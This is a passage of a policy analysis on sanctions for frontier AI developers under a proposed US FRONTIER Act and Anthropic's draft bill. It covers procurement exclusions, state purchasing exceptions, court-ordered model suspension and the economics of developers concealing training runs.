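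Officials could still undermine an exclusion by explaining it badly. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster. A risk that exists now therefore counts as imminent even if the disaster is years away. If an official excluded the developer with the hidden run and wrote that nobody knew whether its model could help build a cyberweapon, the developer could argue that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason. That would make the exclusion unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the Washington district court to have it set aside.

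The clause might affect export sanctions more. The June 2026 letter that took Anthropic's models off the market cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain them. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have replied that officials really feared a large cyberattack, which the Act lists as a catastrophic risk. Commerce could have answered that it was controlling where the models went, which is a separate matter. It is unclear who would have won, and a future Commerce Secretary would have good reason to cite only diversion in such a letter.

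Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence. Under section 8, other laws can authorise such an action only if they expressly refer to the section. A provision on missing returns could include that reference and state that exclusion applies in addition to the Act's fines, which would answer the argument that Congress had already chosen the penalty.

### What could a state do with its own purchasing?

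Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says it is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still make rules "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments".

A cautious state could refuse to buy AI systems from large developers that had not registered with Commerce. Registration would be easy to check, because the Act requires the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered developers. The state would also need a signed statement from any bidder missing from the list, because that bidder might be too small to have to register.

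A bolder state could require any company selling it an AI system to notify a state office within 30 days of starting a training run above 10^26 operations. Section 9 would probably forbid a general law like this, because the section covers disclosures about a model's training that relate to catastrophic risks. The requirement has a decent chance of surviving as a condition of sale, since the exception does not restrict the conditions a state may set. The state might then learn about training runs that the Act, as introduced, does not require anyone to report to the federal government.

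The exception covers only purchases of AI systems, so a state could not safely stop buying a company's email service because its AI laboratory had not filed. It mentions only purchasing by "State governments", and whether it includes cities and counties is unclear. It also protects these state powers only from section 9, so a developer could still argue that the Wisconsin labour case forbids a state to bar companies for breaking a federal law. A state would be safer asking for information it can use as a buyer, such as which models in training might replace the one it is paying for.

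Developers would object, with some reason, that fifty sets of purchasing rules would recreate the patchwork of state regulation that Rep. Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent. But the bill's sponsors wrote the exception themselves. One state's contracts would matter little to a company the size of Anthropic. A group of large states asking for the same notice would matter more, and would spare developers from filling in a different form for each state.

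### How does Anthropic's bill compare?

Anthropic's proposals appear in two documents, one public and one leaked. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed fining companies for missing evaluations, safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines that would grow with worldwide revenue and repeated violations. It also offered lawmakers an option that comes close to a sanction for failing to report. If a developer had not published its required reports, an agency could prohibit it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation.

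Unlike a contract ban, that sanction would hurt a developer with no government customers. The framework would also cover more companies than the FRONTIER Act, because it covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations and applies to developers with either high AI revenue or high research spending. It would therefore include a laboratory that spent more than $1 billion a year and sold nothing. But the framework does not require developers to announce training runs, and it gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

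The leaked document is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not block a model just because its developer failed to report it, so on this point the draft is weaker than the June framework.

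Commerce would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), who criticizes the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

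Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response in full. Cimino said the power to halt a model should be guarded against abuse, but the bar for using it could not be so high that nobody ever did. He said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws, and that the draft did not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls".

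That last remark matters for collateral sanctions because it suggests that the draft would still let officials send a letter like the one in June. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that only a court may suspend a model, since the June letter had that effect. Judges would have to decide when an export control amounts to a suspension.

Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. The June shutdown worked this way but without proper rules, and Mowshowitz would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court. That is persuasive for an emergency, when a delay of weeks could be disastrous. Going to court first makes much more sense when the only problem is paperwork, though even then it can leave a sanction unused. California's conflict-minerals bar, which applies only after an SEC case is finished, has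 probably never excluded anyone.

Commerce would need information to use whichever power Congress chose. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have to prove its case to a judge, often with facts that only the developer and an evaluator paid by the developer have. Requiring stricter proof to block a model therefore strengthens the case for penalising developers that withhold reports.

### What are the main objections?

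**Agencies would lose the best tools.** If a department has to stop using a leading model, its staff may do worse work and the public may suffer. But if the developer has only failed to file a return, it can end the exclusion by submitting a list of training runs, and the agency would learn something useful about a supplier that refused. The objection is stronger against a fixed one-year exclusion for a false return, because the developer cannot end it early by complying. Waivers would reduce the harm to agencies, but if the best developer always got one, the sanction would work only on its weaker competitors.

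**Companies would leave the government market.** This is a serious problem if the duty to report comes from a contract clause, because a company can escape it by giving up the contract. If the duty comes from the FRONTIER Act, a company gains very little by leaving, since it would still have to file reports and pay any fines. Some developers might leave anyway because they thought selling to the government had become too risky. Anthropic's experience in 2026 probably did more to create that fear than a filing rule would, and a published rule with a 30-day warning should worry companies less than an announcement on social media.

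A harsher sanction gives a developer more reason to hide its training runs, and a company that has already missed a deadline may decide to keep quiet. Suppose secrecy is worth *b* to the developer, and it would lose *c* by coming forward or *h* if caught, which happens with probability *p*. It will hide the run if *b* + *c* is greater than *p* × *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is $30 million, *h* is $400 million and *p* is 10 per cent. Hiding the run then has an expected cost of $40 million. If there is no penalty for coming forward, the developer reports the run, because $30 million is less than $40 million. If every late filer faces a fixed exclusion that costs this developer $15 million, the total cost of coming forward rises to $45 million and it hides the run. With these odds, cutting the cost of confession by $1 million has the same effect as raising the penalty for concealment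 by $10 million. This is a good reason to end exclusion as soon as a late developer files, and to save the heavy penalties for lies.

Raising *p* would help too. In the example, Commerce found out only because of a former employee, so restoring the whistleblower protection from the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would be an easy way to do that.

**Officials could try to use the rule against critics.** An automatic trigger and a public register would leave them few opportunities, but they would still decide whom to investigate for false returns and who gets a waiver. An agency could refuse a waiver to a developer that had embarrassed the president and grant one to a rival that had not. Anthropic's framework would forbid an agency from treating developers differently on grounds unrelated to their evaluation record or the capabilities of their models. A similar clause for waivers, together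 with publication, would give a rejected developer grounds and evidence for a court challenge. These safeguards would not stop a determined official, but neither do the present rules, which give officials far more discretion.

On paper, the law would reach some foreign developers. The Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, so a foreign laboratory whose model Americans use may have to register. A fine would be hard to enforce against a company with no offices or assets in the United States, and a contract ban would not affect a laboratory that never sells to US agencies. But if the ban applied to products as well as companies, agencies could not buy an American company's service built on an unregistered foreign model, even one whose weights anybody can download.

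American developers might still complain about a burden their foreign rivals escape. A quarterly list of training runs costs very little to prepare, but some companies would worry that it could leak and show competitors their plans. Commerce would have to keep the lists confidential, as the Act already requires for incident reports. To make a laboratory in China report its training, the United States would have to rely on something the laboratory needs, such as access to American chips.
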